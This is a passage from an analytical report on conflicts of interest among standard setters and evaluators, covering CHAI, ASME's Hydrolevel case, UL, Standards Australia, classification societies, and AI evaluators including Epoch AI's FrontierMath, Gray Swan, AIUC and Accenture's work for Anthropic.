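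- A company that both supplies test data and sells AI models must put a firewall between the two businesses.
- A first careless or deliberate breach brings a written warning, a second brings three months off CHAI's list, and a third brings removal, with a chance to return after a year.

The ban on result-based pay and the public disclosure are both valuable, but the developer being tested is typically the customer. It chooses the provider, specifies the data and decides whether anyone else sees the results, because publication in CHAI's registry is optional. A developer could hire three providers and publish only the most favourable report. Anderson had recognised this risk earlier in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, where he expected that members might want to standardise the labs so that developers could not shop around for the best result.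 Standard methods would help, but a developer could still withhold a bad report.

The policy also does not cover CHAI's own income. It applies to organisations that supply, curate or process data for AI models, so it would not apply to a revenue-sharing deal between CHAI and a company that CHAI certifies.

#### The objections and CHAI's reply

Start-ups and their investors objected first. Reader (2024) reported in March that CHAI had left them out of its planning. At a congressional hearing in May, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that the arrangement did not "pass the smell test" and saw signs of attempted regulatory capture. She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, was using more than 200 AI systems. Late in 2024, she and three Republican colleagues asked the health department to withdraw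 its support for the assurance labs. According to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, they were most troubled that the labs might charge fees and be made up of companies competing with the firms they tested.

In October 2025 two Trump administration officials, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA head Marty Makary, accused CHAI of "regulatory outsourcing" in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the previous administration had given large technology companies the power to stifle start-ups. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

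Anderson replied that people had mistaken an interest in transparency for an ambition to be a gatekeeper. He said CHAI had met officials at their request and brought them doctors, nurses and start-up founders they needed to hear from.

He was right that CHAI never regulated anyone. The Biden administration had talked about private labs but had not made companies use them, so O'Neill and Makary overstated their case. By Carpenter and Moss's test this was not capture, because no policy had shifted in the industry's favour. But the legislators' narrower complaint, that a company should not have to pay its competitor to evaluate its product, was sound, and CHAI never really answered it. Some of the critics also had money at stake, including the venture capital firm a16z, which backs start-ups that the standards might have slowed down.

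#### Where CHAI stands in late 2026

By the time of the op-ed, CHAI had already dropped the labs. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed around the start of 2025 because hospitals cared more about monitoring AI after buying it than about testing it beforehand. CHAI announced the change only in June 2025, when it presented a group of companies that mostly sell AI management software. Becker's Hospital Review still credited it with two assurance labs that October. The confusion is understandable because one partner, BeeKeeper AI, was testing heart-failure algorithms on data from two medical schools, which is close to what a lab would have done. In February 2026, CHAI renamed the scheme and asked the companies to stop calling themselves certified.

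Amazon and Microsoft both left. Fierce Healthcare linked their departure to the administration's attacks. Neither company had made that link when STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported that Amazon had not renewed its membership and Microsoft was reviewing its own. Anderson said that no hospital or other care provider had followed them.

CHAI now does its most influential work through the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor that has to maintain its own firewall between accreditation and a consulting arm. When the two announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) expected their guidance to reach more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. In 2026 CHAI published playbooks on managing AI, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. The certification covers how a hospital manages its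 AI and does not approve individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first to earn it that August.

Certifying hospitals is a good way to reduce the original conflict, because a technology company gains much less from a hospital's certificate than from a verdict on its own product. It doesn't remove the conflict, though, because hospitals seeking certification are asked to monitor their AI, and several of CHAI's partners sell software for doing so. If CHAI takes a share of any of those partners' revenue, it profits when hospitals try to meet standards it helped shape. Publishing the revenue-sharing agreements would show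 whether this is a real problem.

CHAI has kept adding projects. In July 2026 it began helping public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026), and in August it formed a group on cybersecurity (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The assurance labs were supposed to supply proof that the industry's tools work, but in a December discussion of state "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision, Anderson said that the lack of such proof was the industry's biggest obstacle (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

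### Independent review mattered more than the size of the stake

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had the largest stake and made billions of dollars from a drug that greatly helped patients. The AMA damaged its reputation through a deal with Sunbeam, from which it never collected royalties. Neither the size of the stake nor secrecy explains the AMA's worse result, since its stake was smaller and it announced the deal itself.

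A better explanation is that the FDA, which had no stake in the Vertex drug, reviewed the results of Vertex's trials before the foundation recommended it. If the foundation's judgement had been bad, the FDA might have caught the mistake. Nobody had tested Sunbeam's thermometers for the AMA, so its seal was based only on the contract. CHAI wanted to create independent testing but proposed a network made up of interested parties, and it abandoned the network before anyone could see how much their interests mattered.

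Independent review protects only against the errors reviewers look for. The FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective but does not consider its price, and the remaining doubts about the foundation concerned price. Similarly, no outside test of a product would check how the AMA's codes define a new category.

Four cases are too few to prove the point. The Vertex case was also an easy test of the foundation's impartiality, because the drug worked so well that almost any panel would have backed it. A product with a small or disputed benefit would have been a much harder test.

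## Engineering bodies that own testing firms or invest in new technology

Engineering standards often have more influence than a medical association's seal, because governments copy them into law. A body that writes them can badly damage a company with a single letter, even if it owns no shares. Some of these bodies also own testing firms or invest in young companies.

### The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and Hydrolevel

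The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit society, had no stake in the boiler part at issue in its US Supreme Court case. Volunteers from industry and government do much of the work on its engineering codes. Its boiler code was officially only advisory, but 46 US states and all but one Canadian province had adopted it.

A boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode. The code therefore required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops to the lowest visible part of the gauge. A company called McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer competitor, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay, won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. The US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what M&M did next:

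1. John James, an M&M vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin.
2. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get the answer no, and another M&M vice-president put his name to it.
3. The letter went to an ASME employee, the secretary of the main boiler committee, who followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin.
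4. Hardin answered the question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which meant that he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.
5. The secretary signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME's letterhead.
6. M&M told its sales staff to warn customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

The reply said that with a time delay, no one could be certain the water would stay above a dangerous level. It was written in bad faith, and the engineering was also unsound. The appeals court pointed out that a device with a delay would still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough.

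ASME had two good chances to put things right. When Hydrolevel complained in March 1972, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He presented its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. ASME conceded in its reply that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also confirmed the "intent" of the first letter, and customers stayed away. In 1974, after the Wall Street Journal wrote about the affair, another ASME committee investigated. It missed James's part in the original letter and commended him for being forthright. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

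#### Why ASME was liable

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME six to three. Five of the six relied on "apparent authority", the principle that an organisation is responsible for the actions of people it has allowed to speak in its name, even when they act for their own benefit. Hardin's letter hurt Hydrolevel because customers trusted ASME, and only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its volunteers from abusing that trust.

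ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the misconduct or if the volunteers had meant to benefit it. The majority replied that the first rule would reward ASME for knowing as little as possible about its own committees. It rejected the second because the harm was the same whoever Hardin meant to help. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result on the narrower grounds that ASME had never disowned the conduct and the jury had found that ASME approved or adopted it.

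The jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge deducted the $800,000 that other defendants had paid to settle and tripled the rest to $7.5 million, as antitrust law requires. That was more than half of ASME's annual budget of about $12 million. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability but thought the award excessive and ordered a new trial on damages.

In dissent, Justice Powell objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to ruinous damages. He was right that no committee could debate every letter. But ASME could have barred people from answering questions they had helped to write, and asked a second expert to check any reply that condemned a product already on sale. Both rules would have affected few letters. The majority also left some room for honest mistakes,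 because it did not rule on interpretations that were made in good faith and reasonably supported on safety grounds.

#### Why a volunteer's tie can matter so much

An inventory of ASME's own investments and income would not have revealed the conflict, because ASME earned nothing from M&M's sales. The conflict came from James's job at M&M, and it became dangerous because his unpaid post at ASME gave him access to its reputation. A volunteer in this position has the body's authority but is paid by an employer with its own interests.

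The inventory therefore has to include committee members' employers and those employers' main competitors. Even that would not have been enough here, because Hardin worked for an insurer, not M&M, and a rule that barred only M&M's employees from answering the question would have let him answer it. Recusal can deal with a volunteer's conflict of interest, but it has to cover everyone who helped to bring the question.

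### UL and its testing company

UL started in Chicago in 1894 as a laboratory that tested electrical products, with money from fire insurers. The insurers had reason to want accurate tests because they paid for fire damage. A new AI standard tied to insurance relies on the same incentive. Fire insurers had less reason to care what the tests cost, since manufacturers paid most of it.

Three organisations now share the UL name. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit, studies hazards such as battery fires. It is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, another non-profit, which writes standards. UL Standards & Engagement controls UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, often against those standards. UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers and took in nearly $3.1 billion in 2025.

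UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The standards body sold the shares, so it received the proceeds of about $946 million and the company received none. Even after later sales, it still controls the company with 94.1% of the voting power, according to UL Solutions' *Definitive Proxy Statement*, dated April 2026. It holds all 123.755 million Class B shares, which make up about 62% of the company's total shares. Each Class B share carries ten votes, while each of the 77.4 million Class A shares carries one.

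The standards body's present holding in UL Solutions would be worth about $9.8 billion at $79.38 a share, the market price quoted in a prospectus for one of the later sales of UL Solutions shares. A 1% rise in the share price would add about $98 million to the holding's value. The standards body also receives dividends, about $12 million for every ten cents a share.

#### The governance between them

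The standards body may nominate four of the company's 12 directors, including the current chair. Its nominees sit on three of the four board committees, all except the audit committee. With 94% of the votes, it can in practice decide the election of the other eight directors. These rights last until April 2031 unless its holding first falls below about 56.4 million Class B shares.

That threshold is low enough that the standards body could sell more than half of its present holding and keep all its rights to nominate directors. It would then own about 28% of the company but still have about 80% of the votes, if the shares it sold became ordinary one-vote shares. Such a sale would reduce its gain from a rise in the share price much more than it would reduce its control.

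The company has safeguards, but they mostly protect other shareholders. The directors the standards body did not nominate meet regularly without its nominees. The board counts all four nominees as independent, but the stock exchange's test concerns a director's relationship with the company and was not designed to establish whether a standard is free from commercial influence. The process of writing the standards protects them better, because the technical committees include manufacturers, regulators and users as well as testers. Such a committee would probably notice a clause that only UL Solutions could test, but it might be less likely to question one that made everyone test a little more.

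#### The case for owning the company

A serious justification for owning a testing firm is that it pays for safety science. Few customers would pay for basic research on how furniture burns, but thousands will pay for a certificate that lets them sell a lamp, and the profits from certification can fund the research. UL Solutions also has so many customers that it doesn't depend on any one manufacturer, so it can fail a product without endangering its business. An evaluator that works for three or four AI developers has far less freedom to do so.

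The weakness of this argument is that the research could be funded without income from testing. A standards body with a holding worth nearly $10 billion could gradually sell it and live on the income from a broad portfolio. It might earn less, and it would lose its say over how the company uses the UL mark, which is a real drawback if a new owner cared more about sales than safety. But it would no longer profit when its standards created work for the company's laboratories. The question is likely to matter for AI too. UL Solutions lists launching AI safety certification among its 2025 achievements, so any future UL standard that called for outside testing of AI products could bring it business.

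### Standards Australia and its venture fund

Standards Australia, the country's main standards body, has sold its assurance business and no longer certifies anything. It has no power to enforce its standards, but Australian laws make many of them compulsory by referring to them. According to Standards Australia's *Who We Are*, it set up a quality-assurance subsidiary in 1990 and sold its commercial assurance business in 2003 to SAI Global, a new company that then floated on the stock exchange. It kept 40% of SAI Global at first but gradually sold the whole holding, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Standards Australia*.

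Standards Australia now has an investment portfolio, the Future Fund, that helps to fund its operations. Its *2025 Annual Review* (2025) valued the fund at A$362.2 million in June 2025. In the year to that date, the organisation spent A$69.2 million on its operations and earned A$53.0 million from them, mostly royalties on sales of its standards. The fund made A$31.9 million, which more than covered the gap. Outside managers run nearly all of the money, through 14 investment funds that hold shares, property, infrastructure and bonds. Some of those funds will own companies that Australian standards affect, but no single standard could have much effect on the value of a portfolio that broad. A standards body can therefore support itself from investments without owning testing laboratories, at least once it has built up enough capital.

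#### The venture arm

Standards Australia uses the name "Future Fund" for both its A$362 million portfolio and its much riskier early-stage investments. On its *Future Fund* page, it invites young companies to approach it and describes early-stage investments around the world. Its venture subsidiary, Kungari, held only A$4.9 million, or just over 1% of the portfolio, and lost 6.3% that year. Because of the shared name, a reader could easily conclude that Standards Australia has the full A$362 million to spend on start-ups.

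The page says the fund looks for companies in sectors where using standards is "critical to success", and for technology that could change how people find and apply standards. A directory entry, starthere.co's *Standards Australia Future Fund*, lists AI among the preferred fields, along with quantum technology, drones and renewable energy, and gives a usual investment of $320,000 to $3.2 million. It also mentions companies in "innovative sectors that may require future standards". The conflict would be worst in these sectors, because nobody knows yet which products will meet the standard, and a body that owns part of one candidate would help to decide.

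The one investment that has attracted press coverage creates a fairly mild conflict of interest by comparison. In May 2025, Startup Daily's *Standards Australia makes its first VC play* reported that Kungari had supplied around a third of a $3.8 million funding round for CalcTree, whose software helps engineers manage calculations. Capital Brief's *Engineering software startup CalcTree gets $3.8m in pre-seed funding* named several large engineering firms among its users. A standard is unlikely to approve or reject CalcTree's software as it might a beam or boiler. CalcTree could still gain if standards required more calculations, or if Standards Australia gave it better access to the standards' text than its competitors had.

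Kungari seems to have a larger investment elsewhere. The accounts show that it bought A$4.17 million of shares in one unlisted company in the year to June 2024, which is more than the whole CalcTree round. They do not name the company, so readers cannot tell from them whether Standards Australia is writing rules for a business it partly owns.

#### The conflict rules

The published rules concentrate on individuals. Standards Australia's *Governance* page says that members of the board and its committees must disclose any actual, potential or perceived conflict and must not use what they learn for their own benefit. A separate Standards Australia policy requires the people who write standards to declare relevant interests "at all levels of participation", subject to their privacy rights. A Standards Australia privacy notice indicates that other committee members may see those declarations.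 Under rules like these, James would have had to declare his job at M&M, which was already known, but ASME needed to know that he had helped to write the question.

These rules are less useful for Kungari, because the stake belongs to Standards Australia itself. Standards Australia's structure also makes the conflict harder to manage. One of Kungari's directors chairs the board committee that oversees standards development, and the chair of the whole board attends meetings of both as an observer. Perhaps neither has anything personal to gain, but the director has a duty both to help the venture arm succeed and to keep the standards impartial. A firewall would normally give those duties to different people.

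In other respects the standards committee is well designed. Its members include a government official, the head of a consumer law centre and a manager from the national accreditor of laboratories, as well as people from industry. The OECD recommended this kind of mix to stop incumbents from writing standards for themselves. It also helps guard against the body's own conflicts of interest, provided the members know what Kungari owns.

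A simpler solution would be to sell Kungari's investments, which would remove the conflict at very little cost. If the investments doubled in value, Standards Australia would gain A$4.9 million, less than it earned in two months from the rest of the fund. That is too little to justify much risk to its reputation.

### Ship classification societies

Classification societies, such as Norway's DNV, have combined these jobs for much longer. They write technical rules for ships, check that ships meet them and issue safety certificates on behalf of many governments. A ship without a certificate from a recognised society can hardly trade, because insurers, ports and cargo owners expect one. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it. DNV also sells advice and has a venture arm, so it could in principle end up inspecting equipment made by a company it partly owns.

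European Union regulation 391/2009 sets independence rules for the classification societies that member states rely on. Shipowners, shipbuilders and others who make, equip, repair or operate ships commercially must not control a society, and a society must not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. A society or individual surveyor with business, personal or family links to a ship's owner or operator must not certify that ship. International rules also classify inspection bodies by how separate they are from what they inspect.

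The EU adopted much of this system after the tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship, and French courts later convicted it, along with the oil company Total and others, over the pollution. RINA's financial tie was the usual client fee, not a shareholding. A shipowner who dislikes a strict surveyor can take the ship to another society, which gives every society a reason to be lenient. The 2009 regulation therefore requires a society that loses a ship to give its successor the vessel's complete history, so that the owner cannot hide unrepaired defects by switching.

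The EU's criteria are better suited to fees and outside control than to venture investments. They prevent an engine maker from controlling a classification society, but they contain much less about a society that buys 5% of an engine maker. The ban on links to the ship's owner or operator would not obviously cover that stake, because the engine maker is neither. A society with a venture arm therefore needs its own rules for these investments, such as having another society approve any equipment from a company it has invested in.

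### A stake in one maker and a stake in testing

A standard setter with a stake in a manufacturer has a reason to favour that company, while one with a stake in a testing firm has a reason to favour more testing, and more expensive testing, for everyone. The conflict over testing is less unfair to any one company, but it can cost the public just as much and is harder to notice.

Suppose a new standard requires an extra test that costs each of 5,000 manufacturers $10,000 a year, or $50 million in total. If the standard setter's testing company wins 40% of the work and keeps a fifth of that revenue as profit, the company makes $4 million a year. A standard setter that owned 62% of the company, as UL's does, would gain about $2.5 million a year. If it instead owned a tenth of one manufacturer, and a biased standard shut out a rival and raised that manufacturer's profits by $10 million, it would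 gain only $1 million.

The excluded rival could lose its whole business, so it would complain and perhaps sue, as Hydrolevel did. But none of the 5,000 manufacturers would sue over $10,000, and most would pass the cost on to customers who had never heard of the test. Large manufacturers might even welcome the test, because a fixed cost is a heavier burden on their smaller competitors.

It is also hard to prove that a test is unnecessary, because an extra test might prevent enough fires to justify its cost. Before the standard setter adopts the test, someone who earns nothing from testing should therefore estimate how many injuries it would prevent and what it would cost. Insurers are well placed to supply the figures on fires, but not to judge the cost to manufacturers.

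A standard setter that owns a testing firm has a reason to write demanding standards but apply them leniently. The firm earns its fee whether a product passes or fails, and a manufacturer who expects a failure may go to another laboratory. Rival laboratories also test products against UL's standards, which limits what UL Solutions can charge. But more laboratories give manufacturers more chances to find a lenient one, a problem the EU had to deal with in shipping. A standard setter that owns a tester therefore needs rivals to keep the price down and someone independent to retest a sample of the products its own laboratories have passed.

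## AI evaluators and safety groups with stakes in AI companies

Few organisations that test AI or campaign for its safety own shares in the developers they judge, and none has a holding nearly as large as UL's in UL Solutions. Their financial ties are less obvious. A developer may own the test later used to evaluate its model, or a consultancy may earn much more from selling a developer's model than from testing it. The field is also small, and the same donors and staff are involved in several organisations, so a tie that looks minor in one organisation's accounts can matter more when its links to the others are traced.

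### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write a mathematics test, then used the test to advertise a new model. The test, FrontierMath, is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being better at mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, which it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. A revised version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

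The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the questions and had most of the answers. A contractor for Epoch, who posts as Meemi, complained about the secrecy on the forum LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and the terms then came out in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark, and owns them.
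- It has the questions and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, the "holdout set", it would receive only the questions.
- Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

The last term did the most damage. Epoch asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement, so for several weeks the public thought no AI developer was behind FrontierMath. OpenAI could benefit from this without influencing any questions, because a test that looks independent is better advertising.

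Meemi's post said that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems were also unaware of OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement, and that most had expected only Epoch to use their work. According to AiNews, Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, said six of them had told her that nobody informed them.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted a mistake, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3 and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. In that case, Epoch could have told the mathematicians about an unnamed AI sponsor from the start, and anyone who objected could have declined the work.

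#### Whether the access helped OpenAI

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. When Fortune (2025) covered the affair in January, OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access while training o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was not yet finished.

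No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers, but a ban on training would still have left it with an advantage. A developer with the answers can raise its score without training on the test, either by scoring ten versions of a model and reporting the best result, or by studying which topics come up and buying similar practice problems.

The holdout set protects well against blatant cheating but poorly against these subtler advantages. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on a sample of 50 in 19 tests out of 20. A drop from 25% to 2% would therefore stand out, but a drop to 18% could easily be chance. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap from 25% had possible innocent explanations, since the released model differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December and Epoch used a different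 set of problems.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public proactively. Its public *Funders* page now lists its corporate clients. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which has since commissioned harder problems and, in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data.

Epoch's decision to continue was defensible, since it had approached several other funders before OpenAI and tests of this quality are expensive. Letting OpenAI own the problems was a worse decision than taking its money. A sponsor can pay for a benchmark without seeing the solutions, and an evaluator that cannot get those terms should at least refuse any clause that lets the sponsor decide when its name is made public.

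### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit that does research and argues for regulation. In 2024 its lobbying affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans and, in its final form, hire outside auditors. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety and security tools. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature.

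The journalist Sanjana Friedman wrote about the connection that same week in Pirate Wires, a publication unsympathetic to the bill. She called Gray Swan an AI safety compliance company. If that was right, Hendrycks was backing a law that would create customers for his business.

Gray Swan replied that it was "not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company" and that its business did not depend on the bill. It still announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September (Fortune, 2024).

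Gray Swan's denial was fair but addressed only a narrow version of the charge, because a company can profit from a law requiring audits without conducting them. Developers who expect an audit will want to find their models' weaknesses first, and Gray Swan sold tools for doing so. If the bill's passage had raised the company's value by a tenth, Hendrycks's shares would have gained about $2 million. Like UL's holding in its testing company, his stake gave him a reason to want more testing across the industry.

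The divestment is good evidence about his motives. Someone who backed the bill for the money would hardly have surrendered the shares while it still had a chance of becoming law. It also cost him far more than most conflict-of-interest rules ever ask of anyone. (He had been careful elsewhere too. He told TIME that he held no equity in Elon Musk's company xAI, which he advised for a salary of $1 a year.)

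Still, the divestment came late. CAIS had been arguing for the bill, and lawmakers had been considering it for about five months, before the CAIS director gave up his financial interest in the outcome. Had he done so when CAIS took up the bill, opponents would have had to argue about the bill's contents. His unpaid advisory role also left him with some loyalty to Gray Swan, though that is a much weaker tie than $20 million. Who receives the shares in such a divestment also matters. If a director gives them to the organisation he runs, the conflict remains because the organisation now holds the financial interest.

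### AIUC, which writes the standard and arranges the insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers or processing invoices. The standard has about 50 requirements. A business whose agent meets them can get a certificate and then buy insurance against some of the harm the agent might do. In February 2026 AIUC announced its first policy, for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that models sometimes make with confidence) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

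AIUC does nearly all the jobs that a food-safety system would divide among several organisations. It writes the standard, tests the agents and issues the certificates, while the audit firm Schellman gathers evidence about how the customer runs its systems. The cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser pointed out that AIUC also accredits the auditors. Companies seeking certification to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, instead go to certification bodies that an outside accreditor has checked.

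#### Who owns it and who works with it

The investor Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, backed AIUC's $15 million first funding round, which Fortune (2025) reported in July. Press reports from the time also named Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as a backer. AIUC describes its founders as experts from Anthropic. One of them, Rajiv Dattani, sits on the board of METR and used to be its chief operating officer.

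Some of these ties create opposing incentives. An Anthropic co-founder with shares in AIUC would gain if agents that run on Anthropic's models passed easily. A METR report that agents behave dangerously could benefit AIUC, because it would probably make businesses keener to insure them. Neither tie is evidence that anyone has changed a result, but both belong in the two organisations' inventories.

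In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on a certification that the two organizations call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk in AI systems (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the report that many American software companies commission to show that they handle customers' data safely. The partnership could give AIUC-1 some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing.

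But the AICPA's members include the accountants who would sell the new reviews, so the AICPA is not a neutral judge of whether businesses need them. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, has also had one of its own AI systems certified under AIUC-1. If the partnership gave the AICPA a royalty on each certificate, the AICPA would be in much the same position as the American Medical Association was in its deal with Sunbeam.

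#### Testing the insurance argument

Zeltser compared AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers choose and pay them. Many people blame this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, for the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders rejected the comparison. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, summarised their reply by saying that AIUC has "skin in the game", because losses on insured agents reduce its commission. The chief executive, Rune Kvist, had made the broader argument to Fortune that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk.

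The fire insurers behind UL's first laboratory would themselves have borne the cost of a bad standard. Traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so they would bear most of that cost, while AIUC would lose part of its commission.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a certifier with a similar business certifies 200 agents a year at $50,000 each, earning $10 million. Fifty of those customers also buy insurance, paying $5 million in premiums, and the certifier keeps a fifth, or $1 million, as commission. It then loosens the standard. Twenty more customers buy a certificate but no insurance, and claims from the insured customers rise by $2 million. The insurers respond by halving the commission.

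| Effect over a year | Certifier | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from 20 new customers | +$1 million | 0 |
| Extra claims | 0 | −$2 million |
| Commission halved | −$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Total | +$0.5 million | −$1.5 million |

The certifier does lose commission, just as AIUC's founders say. It still comes out ahead, because certificates earn it much more than insurance does.

If the insurers withdrew, the certifier would lose all $1 million in commission and perhaps also the $2.5 million in fees from the 50 customers who came for the cover. If it lost both, it would be $2.5 million worse off, even after gaining $1 million from the new customers. On these figures, a lax standard is profitable on average only if the chance of losing the insurers is below one in six. The threat of withdrawal therefore does more to keep the certifier honest than the commission does, and it works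 best if the insurers see the test results themselves and would be quick to leave.

Even careful insurers care only about the losses they cover. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice and none of them can prove a loss, there may be no claim. Insurers can also protect themselves by raising premiums or excluding a risk, without asking anyone to make the agent safer. Claims can take years to arrive, and a start-up needs customers now.

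Another check on AIUC is that it developed the standard with a consortium of corporate security chiefs. Their companies buy AI agents and would suffer if a certificate meant nothing, so they have a better reason than vendors to want strict rules. AIUC could strengthen its case considerably by letting those buyers and the insurers approve changes to the standard, and by having someone else accredit auditors. It should also publish how much of its income comes from certificates and how much from insurance, since the founders' argument depends on that split.

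### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Since September 2026, it has also had the job of evaluating those models.

1. In December 2025 the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, a programming tool, in Anthropic's largest deployment to date. The two also planned joint products and a jointly funded centre for designing them.
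2. In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty had done safety work for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.
3. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, inside the company. Faculty leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

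In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture's investment is unusual because evaluators normally receive money rather than invest it. It makes sense if Accenture hopes to sell evaluations to other developers. That would give Accenture a reason to protect its reputation for honest testing, but also to keep Anthropic, its first big customer, happy.

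#### Anthropic's test and a stricter one

Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it looks for evaluators that do not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement listed Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators.

Accenture as a whole easily passes the financial part of the test. It takes in about $70 billion a year. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in equal instalments, it would add $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3%, which is far below any auditor's fee limit. But if that $200 million all went to Accenture's Faculty unit, which has about 400 staff, it would come to $500,000 per employee, probably enough to make Anthropic the unit's most important client by a wide margin. Some of the money will presumably go elsewhere, but auditors' rules on single offices are meant to catch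 this kind of dependence.

Accenture's operational dependence on Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Accenture has trained thousands of people on Claude, its programmers use Anthropic's tools, and it advertises "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" to its clients. It could switch to another developer's models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. But switching would be slow and waste much of that training.

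The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a tougher test on the day of the Accenture announcement. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies in which they work. Accenture plainly fails this condition. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Forum's open letter, which does not name Accenture, and they may not have known about the deal.

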